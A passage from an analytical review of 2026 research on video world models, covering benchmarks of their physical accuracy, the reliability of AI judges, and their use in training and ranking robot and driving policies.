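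What a model learns from such training depends on the examples. Xie and Alanwar also trained the V-JEPA 2 predictor on natural video with parts of the picture hidden until the end of the clip. Afterwards, its predictions included a hidden moving ball for longer, but mostly placed it where it had disappeared. After 0.8 seconds, its prediction was closest to a stationary ball in 77% of scenes and to a moving one in 18%. Most hidden things in everyday footage do stay where they are. A model with the same tendency would predict that the cat was still on the floor.

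### State that a program can look up

Everything so far concerns geometry that researchers inferred from a network's activity or from its clips. Explicit state is easier to check for, because someone only has to ask whether a program can look things up. In the survey of 163 papers by Wang and colleagues, only six models let a program do this for named objects or physical parameters. Other kinds of feedback were more common:

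| What a program can obtain | Papers that offer it | Papers that don't | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or state of the camera, vehicle or robot itself | 65 | 74 | 24 |
| Sensor-style output, such as depth or a laser scan | 45 | 113 | 5 |
| A reward, or a signal that the task is over | 20 | 137 | 6 |
| State of other named objects, or physical parameters | 6 | 157 | 0 |

Of the six, Playable Environments keeps the position and pose of each object, and TrafficBots tracks road users by type. VectorWorld outputs a map of lanes and vehicles instead of pictures. PIN-WM identifies physical parameters of objects, GigaWorld-0 exposes the dynamics of joints, and OrbiSim calculates an explicit physical state before a separate module draws the images. None of the six is the kind of text-to-video product TMTPost meant, because the survey left those out. The survey also excluded company systems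 without a formal paper, such as Genie 3, from its counts.

The figure of 6 in 163 supports Li's claim about explicit structure and if anything broadens it, since the survey covers models built to act as environments. The figure doesn't measure implicit geometry, because Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude unreadable codes inside a network. A model could represent a kitchen perfectly in such codes and still be among the other 157.

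Developers could run software on the finished clip to estimate where everything is. Wang and colleagues accept that this may be useful but warn that it isn't equivalent to reading the state directly. Suppose a generator draws the mug 10% larger when the camera returns. The software would estimate that the mug had grown or come closer, which is an accurate description of the clip. With a stored state, the program could compare the clip with that state and find the mistake.

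Attaching a probe like Huang and colleagues' to Wan would bypass the drawing but still wouldn't recover the scene's full state. It would yield depth and a point cloud, which the survey classes as sensor output. The points wouldn't be labeled as belonging to the mug, and they wouldn't include its weight. Designs that store such facts separately avoid this problem, but they have to keep the record up to date.

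## Whether generated motion obeys physical law

A generator that keeps track of a mug's position may still show the mug sliding in a way that breaks physical law, even in full view. Li's impossible flames are this kind of error, and Google implies that it has reduced such errors when it says its newest video model handles gravity better. Several research groups measured these errors in 2026.

### How researchers test motion

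In most tests, a human or AI judge watches a clip and rates its physics, often using a rubric of specific things to check. This method works for almost any scene, but judges miss small errors, such as a ball that lands a few hundredths of a second late.

Other researchers film a real event and measure how closely a generator's version matches it. Physics-IQ, a well-known benchmark of this type discussed in *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), has 66 scenes and scores such things as how far the moving areas in the two videos overlap. Comparison with film can catch wrong speeds and distances, but Lin and colleagues object that it assumes only one correct continuation. If the first frame shows a hand about to push an opaque mug, a short slide and a long one are both possible, because the mug could be full or empty. A generator that picks the short slide loses marks if the experimenters'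 mug was empty.

A third method avoids this problem by checking a relation between two objects in the same clip. A ball dropped from height h takes this long to land:

t = √(2h/g)

A ball dropped from height h takes √(2h/g) to land, and one dropped from 4h takes √(8h/g), which is twice as long. For example, a ball dropped from half a metre lands after 0.32 seconds and one dropped from two metres after 0.64. Playing the clip at half speed doubles both times, so their ratio is still 1 to 2. The ratio also stays the same if the balls are toys filmed close up. As long as both balls are equally far from the camera, a researcher can measure heights in pixels and times in frames without knowing the scale of the scene or the frame rate.

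However, some errors cancel out. If gravity is 17% too weak for both balls, each takes about 10% longer to land and the ratio is still correct. The test can't distinguish weaker gravity from slow motion.

### Scores from a rubric

In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave ten generators 245 captions, each describing a simple event and its outcome. In one, someone turns the key switch on a desk lamp and the lamp lights. Language models drafted a rubric for each caption, and people revised it before anyone saw a video. An AI agent then checked the clips against the rubrics, and human annotators verified each verdict.

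Every clip received two scores from 1 to 5. The caption score measures how fully the clip shows what the caption describes. A clip gets 5 if nothing is missing, 4 if only minor details are missing, and 3 or less if a main object or event is missing. The physics score depends mostly on the worst error. An object that vanishes without cause limits the score to 1, and a central event that goes wrong limits it to 2. A missing side effect, such as a desk that stays dark under a lit lamp, limits it to 3. Each further serious error takes off another point.

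The joint score is the percentage of all clips that get at least 4 on both scales. These are the results for the top four models:

| Model | Mechanics | Optics | Heat | Electricity | Acoustics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 48.00% | 48.98% | 38.00% | 56.00% | 30.00% | 44.20% |
| Veo 3.1 | 44.00% | 48.00% | 36.00% | 38.00% | 15.00% | 36.20% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 14.67% | 28.00% | 18.00% | 4.00% | 10.00% | 14.93% |
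| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 21.33% | 26.00% | 2.00% | 20.00% | 5.00% | 14.87% |

The clips are silent, so acoustics covers only visible effects of sound, such as ripples in water beside a loudspeaker. Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1 are commercial models. HunyuanVideo 1.5, the best of the eight open models, scored about a third as high as Seedance.

The joint score corrects a flaw in older tests, which rated the physics of every clip. A nearly motionless clip in which nobody touches the lamp could get a high physics score because nothing in it can break a physical law. Chen and colleagues found that a quarter of the clips never showed the event. The share was 5.7% for Seedance 2.5 and 8.6% for Veo 3.1, but between 20.0% and 44.5% for the open models. Under the older method, Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B, a small NVIDIA model, would have ranked second of the ten models for physics, ahead of Veo 3.1. Its joint score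 of 6.69% put it eighth.

However, the joint score also measures how well a model follows instructions. Veo 3.1's joint score was more than twice Wan 2.2's, but much of that lead came from showing what the caption asked for. Among clips that showed the event, the average physics scores were fairly close, at 3.57 for Veo and 3.34 for Wan.

Chen and colleagues report that 74.1% of the clips that fully showed the event had plausible physics. This figure probably overstates how well the generators follow physical law. The captions state the outcome, so a clip in which someone turns the switch and the lamp stays dark fails on the caption score and drops out of the calculation, even though the failure is physical.

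The physical errors were usually serious. Of the clips that showed the event at least in part, 52.9% had no physical error and 40.8% had one serious enough to limit the score to 1 or 2. In one clip, a spoon stirring ketchup and mustard jumps to a new position in about a tenth of a second. In another, the lights on a toy fire engine are lit before a finger reaches the button that should turn them on.

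These results support Li's view that the models are unreliable, but they don't quite fit her contrast between looking right and being right. A jumping spoon looks wrong to anyone, so the generated videos are often implausible as well as inaccurate. The rubric checks only the direction and order of changes, not their speed. A ball that falls too slowly would pass, so a test of accuracy would presumably give lower scores.

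### Scores from paired objects

In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy with relations like the one between the two falling balls. They filmed pairs of objects in controlled experiments and kept 401 scenes, then edited the backgrounds and lighting of some to bring the total to 529. They gave six generators the first frame of each scene and a prompt, and used software to track the objects in the resulting clips.

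For each pair, the researchers calculated two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal. For falling balls, these can be each ball's height divided by the square of its fall time. The score is:

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

A perfect match scores 1. If balls dropped from h and 4h land together, one quantity is four times the other and the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A clip scores 0 if its objects don't move in roughly the correct direction. The projectile and momentum setups only require the correct object to travel farther, and their score is the share of clips in which it does.

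| Setup | What should happen | Wan 2.2 (14B) | Gemini Omni | Veo 3.1 | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | fall times follow the square root of height | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Bouncing | both balls rebound to the same fraction of their drop height | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Friction | light and heavy blocks slide down matching ramps in the same time | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
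| Rolling | a hollow cylinder takes longer than a solid one | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Projectiles | the ball released higher up lands farther away | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Momentum | a faster ball pushes a block farther, and a lighter block goes farther | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Springs | stretch is proportional to the hanging mass | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Pendulums | swing times follow the square root of length | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
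| Average | | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The other three generators averaged between 0.15 and 0.21. Real footage scored close to 1, though not exactly 1 because tracking and experiments are imperfect, so measurement error can't explain the generators' results.

All six generators scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard benchmark of visual quality. The results show that a model can have a high visual score and poor physics, as Li says. Thozhiyoor and colleagues go further and conclude that visual quality and physical accuracy are nearly unrelated. Their data can't establish this, because the six visual scores are too similar to test whether better-looking models are more accurate.

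The differences between setups suggest that the generators may be copying one object's motion to the other rather than computing how the two should differ. A generator that did this would score 1 for friction, where the blocks should arrive together, and about 0.93 for rolling, where even a thin hollow cylinder takes only 15% longer than a solid one. It would fail on projectiles and momentum, where the two outcomes have to differ. Gemini Omni's scores follow this pattern, and so do some sample clips from Veo 3.1, in which pendulums of different lengths swing in about the same time and light and heavy blocks stretch their springs by similar amounts. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the momentum setup also involves a collision, which is difficult in itself.

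### Differences between laws

Lin and colleagues had people rate eight generators on 13 physical laws. Each generator made 250 clips, starting from a first frame and a prompt that stated the expected outcome. The team recruited 459 people from universities, mostly students, and discarded the ratings of 107 who seemed careless. The remaining raters gave these average scores, from 1 (completely implausible) to 5 (completely plausible), with some of the less common laws combined:

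| Law | Eight generators | Wan 2.2 (14B) | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (direction after a collision) | 2.67 | 3.15 | 2.94 |
| Collision (strength of the response) | 2.68 | 3.13 | 2.99 |
| Gravity | 2.81 | 3.23 | 3.21 |
| Behaviour of materials | 2.84 | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| Inertia | 2.85 | 3.23 | 3.32 |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 2.97 | 3.49 | 3.30 |
| Liquids meeting solids, and floating | 2.99 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
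| Flow of liquids | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.82 |
| Liquids keep their volume | 3.16 | 3.21 | 3.51 |
| Shadows and reflections | 3.24 | 3.55 | 3.69 |

The generators did worst when objects collided and best with light. Lin and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is working out what happens at contact. Eight of the ten models Chen and colleagues tested also did best on optics, perhaps, they suggest, because training footage is full of clear examples of shadows and reflections.

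The usual training loss may also contribute, because it gives little weight to small areas. A collision typically occupies a small part of the picture for a frame or two, while a shadow can fill much of the picture for the whole clip. If the loss does contribute, giving contacts more weight in training should help, but none of these studies tried this.

Wan 2.2 and Veo 3.1 both scored 3.28 overall, but Veo was much better with liquids and Wan was slightly better with most aspects of solid objects. It is unclear how far 3.28 falls short of reality, because the study included only generated clips and the raters might not have given real footage a perfect 5.

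### Asking a generator to break a law

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, tested seven models that generate video and sound together. They wrote 268 prompts for ordinary events, such as someone turning up the volume of a speaker, and 53 for impossible ones, such as thunder before the lightning flash. Three people judged each clip. To pass, a clip needed correct physics in the video, in the sound and in the match between them. For an impossible prompt, "correct" meant showing the violation the prompt asked for.

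| Model | Ordinary prompts, picture only | Ordinary prompts, full test | Impossible prompts, full test | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.840 | 0.660 | 0.208 | 68.5% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 0.716 | 0.343 | 0.189 | 44.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.519 | 0.216 | 0.113 | 47.7% |

The low scores on ordinary prompts are due in large part to sound. Veo 3.1 passed about half the time when judged on the picture alone. All three models also did worse when an action had to change the sound. Seedance 2.0 scored 0.732 when the scene stayed the same and 0.552 when something happened to the source of the sound.

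The failures on impossible prompts were sometimes ingenious. In one prompt, a ball makes a splashing sound as it bounces on a dry gym floor. Seedance 2.0 covered the floor with a thin layer of water, which made the splash plausible. In another, a voice becomes clearer when the speaker closes a helmet visor. Seedance muffled the voice instead, as a real helmet would.

Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that Seedance 2.0 has fairly strong physical priors (built-in expectations about how the world works) that override the instruction. They think Kling and Veo have weaker priors and also follow such instructions poorly.

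The large drop in Seedance's score is weak evidence for this interpretation. With 53 prompts, the scores correspond to 11 successes for Seedance, 10 for Kling and 6 for Veo. Seedance was no worse than the others at breaking physical laws, and its score fell further because it started higher.

The wet floor is better evidence that the model has learned to make sights and sounds consistent, but a simpler association could also explain it. Splashes nearly always come with water in footage, so a model that had learned only this association would add water to the floor, as would a model that had learned why impacts on water splash. Both would also muffle the voice in the helmet.

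To tell a physical prior from mere habits, researchers could compare impossible prompts with equally strange but possible ones, such as a ball bouncing on the flooded floor of a library. A model with only habits should have trouble generating both kinds of scene, while one with a physical prior should have trouble only with the impossible ones.

Cui and colleagues removed the stated outcome from 195 prompts and had Seedance 2.0 generate the clips again. The two versions scored 0.626 and 0.595, a difference that could easily be chance. So Seedance doesn't depend on the prompt for the outcome, at least in ordinary scenes. It must have learned the usual outcomes, but the test doesn't show whether it learned them as general rules or as many separate examples.

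A conventional simulator can handle many physically impossible requests. For example, its user can make balls fall upwards by changing the sign of the value for gravity. A video generator gives its user no such value to change, whatever it has learned about gravity, and a written instruction is a poor substitute. This supports Li's complaint about the lack of explicit structure more directly than it supports her complaint about accuracy.

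### How reliable the judges are

AI judges would make these tests much cheaper, but they are poor at physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four vision-language models (AI models that answer questions about images or video) correct clips and simulated clips that broke one of their relations. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified only 67% of the clips correctly. It was right on about 90% of the spring clips but fewer than half of the rolling-cylinder clips, no better than guessing. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55%.

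The problem persisted when Chen and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, on their own clips. The model scored a clip that people had judged to obey physical law above one they had judged to violate it about 68% of the time. The figure was 84% when the model judged whether a clip matched its caption.

AI judges are much better at telling real footage from generated video than at deciding which of two generated clips is more physically realistic. *PHYPROBE* (2026), a study from NVIDIA and two Canadian institutions, tested both tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked out the real clip in 95% and 86% of pairs on two benchmarks, but agreed with people about which of two generated clips was more realistic in only 71% and 74% of pairs. A judge trained for the purpose scored at least 98% on the real-versus-generated pairs and 66% to 75% on pairs of generated clips. A judge can identify real footage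 by noticing visual flaws in the generated clip that have nothing to do with physics, so high accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence that it can rank generators.

AI judges also score some clips too high and others too low. In one example from Lin and colleagues, people rated the mirror reflection of a turning teapot 4.7 out of 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1. In another, people gave a clip of a thrown frisbee 1 for gravity, and Gemini gave it 5. Lin and colleagues trained a smaller judge whose average scores were within 3.3% of people's, compared with 16.6% for Gemini. But scores that are too high and too low cancel out in an average, so this doesn't mean that the smaller judge was right about individual clips.

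Averages can still give a reasonable ranking of models. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), an AI judge answered detailed questions about six generators and ranked them in the same order as people did. The comparison covered general quality, and physics was a small part of it. For physical mechanics, the judge received about a dozen frames from roughly the first two seconds of each clip, so it would have missed the problem with the toy fire engine, where the finger reaches the button at 2.3 seconds.

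Human raters also disagree. When two of Lin and colleagues' raters compared the same pair of clips, they preferred the same one 73% of the time. With hundreds of raters, these differences mostly average out, and two random halves of the group ranked the eight generators in nearly the same order. A more serious problem is that people notice only obvious violations, and *PHYPROBE* warns that their standards change as video improves. A score of 3 in 2026 may therefore not mean the same thing as a 3 in 2024.

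The main results on generators don't depend on AI judges. People made or checked the ratings in three of the studies, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues used measurements.

### Newer and larger models

Progress between generations of models is hard to measure because few benchmarks include both. Seedance 2.0 scored 0.660 in the audio-video study and Seedance 2.5 scored 44.20% in Chen and colleagues' test, but these scores can't be compared directly because the tests use different prompts and different rules for passing.

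Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested two generations of Google's models in the same way. In the falling-ball test, Gemini Omni scored 0.295 and the older Veo 3.1 scored 0.524. Omni was also worse at bouncing, but much better at friction and slightly better on average. The scores vary a lot from scene to scene, but they do not support Google's claim that Omni has a better grasp of gravity.

Another model family improved slightly in Lin and colleagues' study, where people gave LTX-2 an overall score of 2.56 and its successor, LTX-2.3, a 2.69.

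The evidence on size is clearer. Three of the studies tested the same two pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger version:

| Test | Cosmos 2.5, 2B | Cosmos 2.5, 14B | Wan 2.2, 5B | Wan 2.2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, joint score | 6.69% | 12.22% | 7.87% | 14.87% |
| Thozhiyoor and colleagues, average | 0.148 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.419 |
| Lin and colleagues, overall rating | 2.58 | 2.91 | 2.63 | 3.28 |

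The larger model did better overall in every comparison. Thozhiyoor and colleagues nevertheless write that increasing a network's size does not improve its physical consistency, because each larger model did worse than the smaller one in at least one setup, such as bouncing for Cosmos and momentum for Wan. It would be fairer to say that larger models do better on average, but not in every setup. Size may not be the cause of the improvement, since larger models can also differ in their design and training data.

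These gains don't show whether a larger model learns laws that hold beyond its training data. Suppose a generator has seen an empty 300-gram mug slide after pushes of up to 0.3 newton-seconds. With the friction used earlier, the strongest push moves the mug 26 centimetres. Doubling that push doubles the mug's starting speed, so the mug slides four times as far, or 102 centimetres. A generator that had learned the law would reproduce this distance, but one that imitated the nearest example would stop the mug at about 26 centimetres, and the clip might still look convincing.

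The earlier research that Shen and colleagues cite found this kind of imitation. A larger model trained on more footage could still improve on most benchmarks, because more of the test scenes would resemble its training footage. None of the benchmarks here can distinguish such imitation from learning the physical law. Researchers would need to know what was in the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely disclose. Researchers can control the data by training their own models on simulated scenes, but those models are usually much smaller than commercial ones.

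Li's claim of a ceiling is therefore unresolved. Scores are low, but they rise with model size, and Shen and colleagues raised them by changing the training loss. Any ceiling is more likely to appear in cases unlike those in the training footage than in everyday scenes.

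## Whether video models can train robots and cars

Li writes in the World Labs essay that renderers' outputs "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". The claim holds up well for buildings, because an architect needs the dimensions of one particular building and a generated video can only show plausible ones. It is harder to judge for robots, because companies and laboratories already use video models for several jobs in robotics and driving, and those jobs require different kinds of accuracy.

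| Use | What the video model has to get right |
|---|---|
| Making training data | the features of the scene that the robot should learn from |
| Ranking policies before real trials | which policy succeeds more often |
| Serving as the starting network for a policy | the next second or two, until new camera images arrive |
| Replacing a physics engine | the result of any action, repeatably and in a form a program can read |

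### Generating rare events for cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a video model to generate situations that its cars rarely encounter. Waymo (2026) says it built this model, the Waymo World Model, by training Genie 3 further for driving. Li classes Genie 3 as a renderer. The Waymo model produces lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so the output includes depth, which ordinary video lacks.

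Engineers can control a simulation with driving commands, a text prompt, or a layout of the road, traffic lights and other road users. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Another begins as a recording of a real encounter with a car going the wrong way, then switches to generated images.

A video model suits this job. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles on their own, but even that much driving includes few tornadoes, while Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of videos. A video model also handles changes of route better than Gaussian splats built from a recorded drive. The splats break up when the simulated car strays too far from the original path, because the recording has no views from there. Waymo's model generates the missing views. The generated street may not match the real one, but a car can learn to drive on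 any realistic street.

How accurate a simulated scene has to be depends on what it is used to teach. A car learning to avoid an elephant needs the animal's size and position to be roughly right, while one learning to brake on snow needs the right friction. At 15 metres per second, a car stops in about 16 metres if the coefficient of friction is 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, and in about 57 metres if it is 0.2, typical of packed snow. A car trained in a simulation that showed snow but kept the dry stopping distance would learn to follow other cars too closely.

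Waymo also uses the model to study whether a car that gave way could have safely gone ahead. The answer depends partly on how the other driver would have reacted, which the original recording can't show. The announcement includes no figures on how accurate such simulations are or how much they improve the company's driving. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that the company expects the simulations to help it expand into more markets.

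Some evidence suggests that robots can learn from generated video too. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly critical of such methods, mentions UniSim, a learned video simulator. Policies trained inside it worked in the real world in some settings, so Li's claim is too strong if taken literally. World Labs' own answer to the problem, listed in its *Research & Insights*, is a pipeline for training robots in simulated copies of real scenes.

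### Why ranking policies is easier than predicting outcomes

Testing a robot policy is slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. Developers who have trained many versions of a policy can use a world model to help choose which ones to test on a real robot, even if the model is often wrong about individual attempts.

Suppose policy A succeeds in 60% of real attempts and policy B in 45%. A world model predicts the outcome of each attempt correctly 70% of the time, whether the attempt really succeeds or fails. If a policy's real success rate is p, its predicted rate is:

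0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

That gives 54% for A and 48% for B. Both figures are wrong, but A still comes out ahead. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 6, so chance can hide it more easily, and the developer needs about 230 simulated attempts per policy to pick A 90% of the time. 1X (2025), a humanoid robot company, uses the same figures to explain why it tests policies in a world model. It says a model that is 70% accurate can identify the better policy 90% of the time when the real gap is 15 points.

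The calculation assumes that the model's errors affect both policies alike. Suppose instead that A fails by dropping things, which the model always predicts correctly, while B fails by narrowly missing its grip, and the model shows half of those misses as successes. A still scores 60%, but B scores 45 + 27.5 = 72.5% and ranks higher. More simulated attempts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

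1X has seen similar errors. When its model had little training data on air fryers, it treated the tray and the body as one piece, so a robot pulling the tray dragged the whole machine off the counter. More recordings of robots using the air fryer fixed this, but the model still struggled with objects missing from its training data.

### Google's test with Veo

Google DeepMind ran one of the larger tests of whether robot policies rank the same in simulation as on real robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The fine-tuned model takes the current images from four cameras and the robot's planned poses, and generates what the cameras would see next. The policy then uses the generated images to choose the robot's next movements.

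The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The versions attempted five kinds of task, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched the eight-second simulations and marked each one as a success or a failure. The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones but ranked the policies accurately. The project used more than 1,600 real trials, including those in later experiments.

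One of the team's measures, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), ignores errors that leave the order unchanged. For n policies with real success rates R₁ to Rₙ, it is:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulation orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0]

Suppose three policies really succeed 60%, 45% and 40% of the time, and the simulation gives them 54%, 40% and 42%. It swaps only the last two, whose real success rates are 5 points apart, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good raises the MMRV only slightly, which is sensible because a developer who chose the wrong one would still have a policy almost as good.

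The researchers also tested whether Veo could predict which changes to a scene would lower a robot's success rate. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower the success rate most and soft toys least. Its predicted success rates had an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones. But a correlation over four conditions is weak evidence, since four unrelated pairs of numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time.

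The videos also exposed dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when asked to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard. The real robot did the same when the team staged both scenes with props. A simulation used like this doesn't have to be right every time, because engineers can safely check each suspected hazard afterwards. But it can still miss hazards, so finding none doesn't prove that a policy is safe.

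Choromanski and colleagues report that Veo had trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects, and sometimes made a new object appear while the gripper was handling another. The team had not yet produced consistent simulations lasting a minute or more.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports closer agreement for a newer world model, HF-WM, which scored six policies over 90 sessions each. Its success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an MMRV of 0.002. The test was easier than Google's in one respect, because HF-WM received each policy's actions in advance, so the policies, unlike Google's, never had to react to a faulty image.

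*DreamTrue* (2026) describes another test with actions fixed in advance, which compared world models with a conventional simulator. The baseline model tended to turn failed grasps into successes, and it overrated bad policies more than good ones. On a line fitted to its results, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would score about 18%, and one with a true rate of 90% about 91%. On average, the baseline still ranked the policies in the right order. Retraining cut the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1.

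### Failures that look like success

A bias towards success is more dangerous when a robot uses the model to choose its actions. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined published robot world models from two families, Cosmos Policy and Ctrl-World. They took recordings of successful attempts and changed the actions, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They then ran the changed actions in a simulator or on a real robot to see which failed.

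On one group of simulated tasks, a published model that scores how likely an attempt is to succeed gave passing scores to about 80% of failed attempts, even after further training on its official data. The team then trained the model on the altered attempts, both failed and successful. In the results below, the number before each arrow is for training on official data alone, and the number after it is for training on official data plus altered attempts. The last column gives the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

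| Task group | Failures rated as successes | Successes rated as failures | Chance of ranking a success higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (source of the altered attempts) | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 99% → 99% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

Before this training, the model barely distinguished successes from failures in any group. The training helped in three groups, including two with no altered attempts in the training data. The model's low error on failures in LIBERO-10 is misleading because it rated nearly every attempt there as a failure.

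In a test with a real robot arm moving a cup, the team checked whether the images a model predicted for a failing attempt looked more like the recorded success or the recorded failure. A model trained only on successes predicted images closer to the success in 27 of 30 cases. Training on altered attempts reduced this to 10 cases in one run and 12 in another.

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to training data that contains only one action for each starting situation. A model can fit such data without learning what a different action would have done. Ordinary footage also lacks these alternatives. In a matched comparison, the scores for success and failure differed by 0.124 with the altered attempts, but by only 0.014 with the same number of ordinary failures, collected by running the policy. Repairing the bias therefore required a particular kind of data, but not explicit geometry or a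 new training objective.

A biased model can also corrupt a policy that learns from it. If the model rewards a near miss as highly as a firm grip, nothing in the training favors the firm grip. *What Should a Robot Dream About?*, a June 2026 essay by a doctoral student who trains robot world models, warns that such a policy would excel in simulation and fail on hardware. The risk is greatest when the policy and the model learned from the same data, since both may then be wrong about the same situations. The essay recommends using the model to narrow down the candidate policies and testing the finalists on a real robot. It also recommends checking simulated rankings against a few real trials and distrusting any policy that leads the model into situations unlike its training data.

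### A video model as a robot's starting network

A robot can also use what a video model has learned without being trained on the model's clips. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 into a robot policy called DreamZero. The NVIDIA team trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of a two-armed robot that people controlled remotely in homes, shops, offices and other places.

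DreamZero predicts the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the movements that should produce it. If o′ stands for the coming frames, a for the robot's actions, h for what the robot has observed so far and c for the instruction, the prediction splits into two parts:

p(o′, a | h, c) = p(o′ | h, c) × p(a | h, o′)

A single network learns both parts. The first is ordinary video prediction, which Wan could already do. The second is inverse dynamics, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines as inferring the most plausible action that would lead from one observation to another.

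Once the robot has moved, real camera images replace the generated ones, so errors can't build up as they do in a long clip. DreamZero generates only eight frames before the real images arrive. If a wall drifted by a tenth of a pixel per frame, as in the earlier Genie 3 example, it would be off by 0.8 pixels after eight frames.

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also turn images and instructions into movements but start from networks trained on still pictures and text. All the tests used unfamiliar places and objects. The "progress" score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks.

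| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, familiar tasks, progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, new tasks, progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Single arm, new tasks, progress | 49% | 33% |
| Single arm, new tasks, completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The VLAs in the table had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. VLAs without that training made almost no progress with the two-armed robot. This is good evidence that starting from a video model helps, although the networks differed in other ways too. The figures for completed tasks are less impressive. DreamZero finished nine of its 40 attempts, and the best VLA finished five of its 40.

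DreamZero could also learn from video that contained no robot commands. Adding 12 minutes of video of people performing nine of the new tasks raised its progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%, and 20 minutes of video of another robot raised it to 55.4%. Each figure is uncertain by about 8 to 10 points, so the gains are promising but imprecise.

Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the generated video, which the robot then carried out. Physical accuracy therefore matters here too, at least for a second or two at a time. In a smaller experiment, the 14-billion-parameter version made 50% progress and a 5-billion-parameter version made 21%, partly because the smaller model generated more false details.

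DreamZero's first version needed 5.7 seconds to plan each 1.6 seconds of movement. The team cut this to 0.15 seconds, but only by using two of NVIDIA's expensive GB200 chips. VLAs can run about three times as fast on consumer hardware. DreamZero is also weak at jobs that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

1X (2026) took a similar approach with its household robot, NEO. It trained a 14-billion-parameter video model on 900 hours of first-person video from people, then on 70 hours from the robot. The model generates a five-second video of NEO doing a task, and a separate network works out the movements. The process took about 12 seconds, which is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

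Choosing better videos seemed to help NEO. Its success rate at pulling out a tissue rose from 30% with one generated clip to 45% with the best of eight. If each figure comes from about 30 attempts, as in the company's other tests, the increase could be due to chance. When a clip was visibly wrong, for example because it showed NEO lifting the whole tissue box, the robot almost always failed.

The company also reports the problem Li describes. Its generated clips can look plausible but get depth, geometry or contact subtly wrong. NEO may then reach too far or not far enough, even though the task succeeds in the clip.

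Li accepts that robotics labs can build on pretrained renderers, "at least conceptually". DreamZero is compatible with her warning because it relies on the renderer's network, while the warning concerns the renderer's outputs. DreamZero also needed 500 hours of robot data, so rendering alone did not make it a planner. But its results are evidence against treating simulation as a necessary step between pixels and actions, since it goes from one to the other without producing any explicit state.

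Li is more sceptical about planners in general. She notes that nearly all impressive robot demonstrations come from constrained laboratory setups with few objects and short tasks. DreamZero's tests in unfamiliar places partly address this concern, but a robot that completes fewer than a quarter of new tasks is far from reliable in a kitchen.

### Replacing a physics engine

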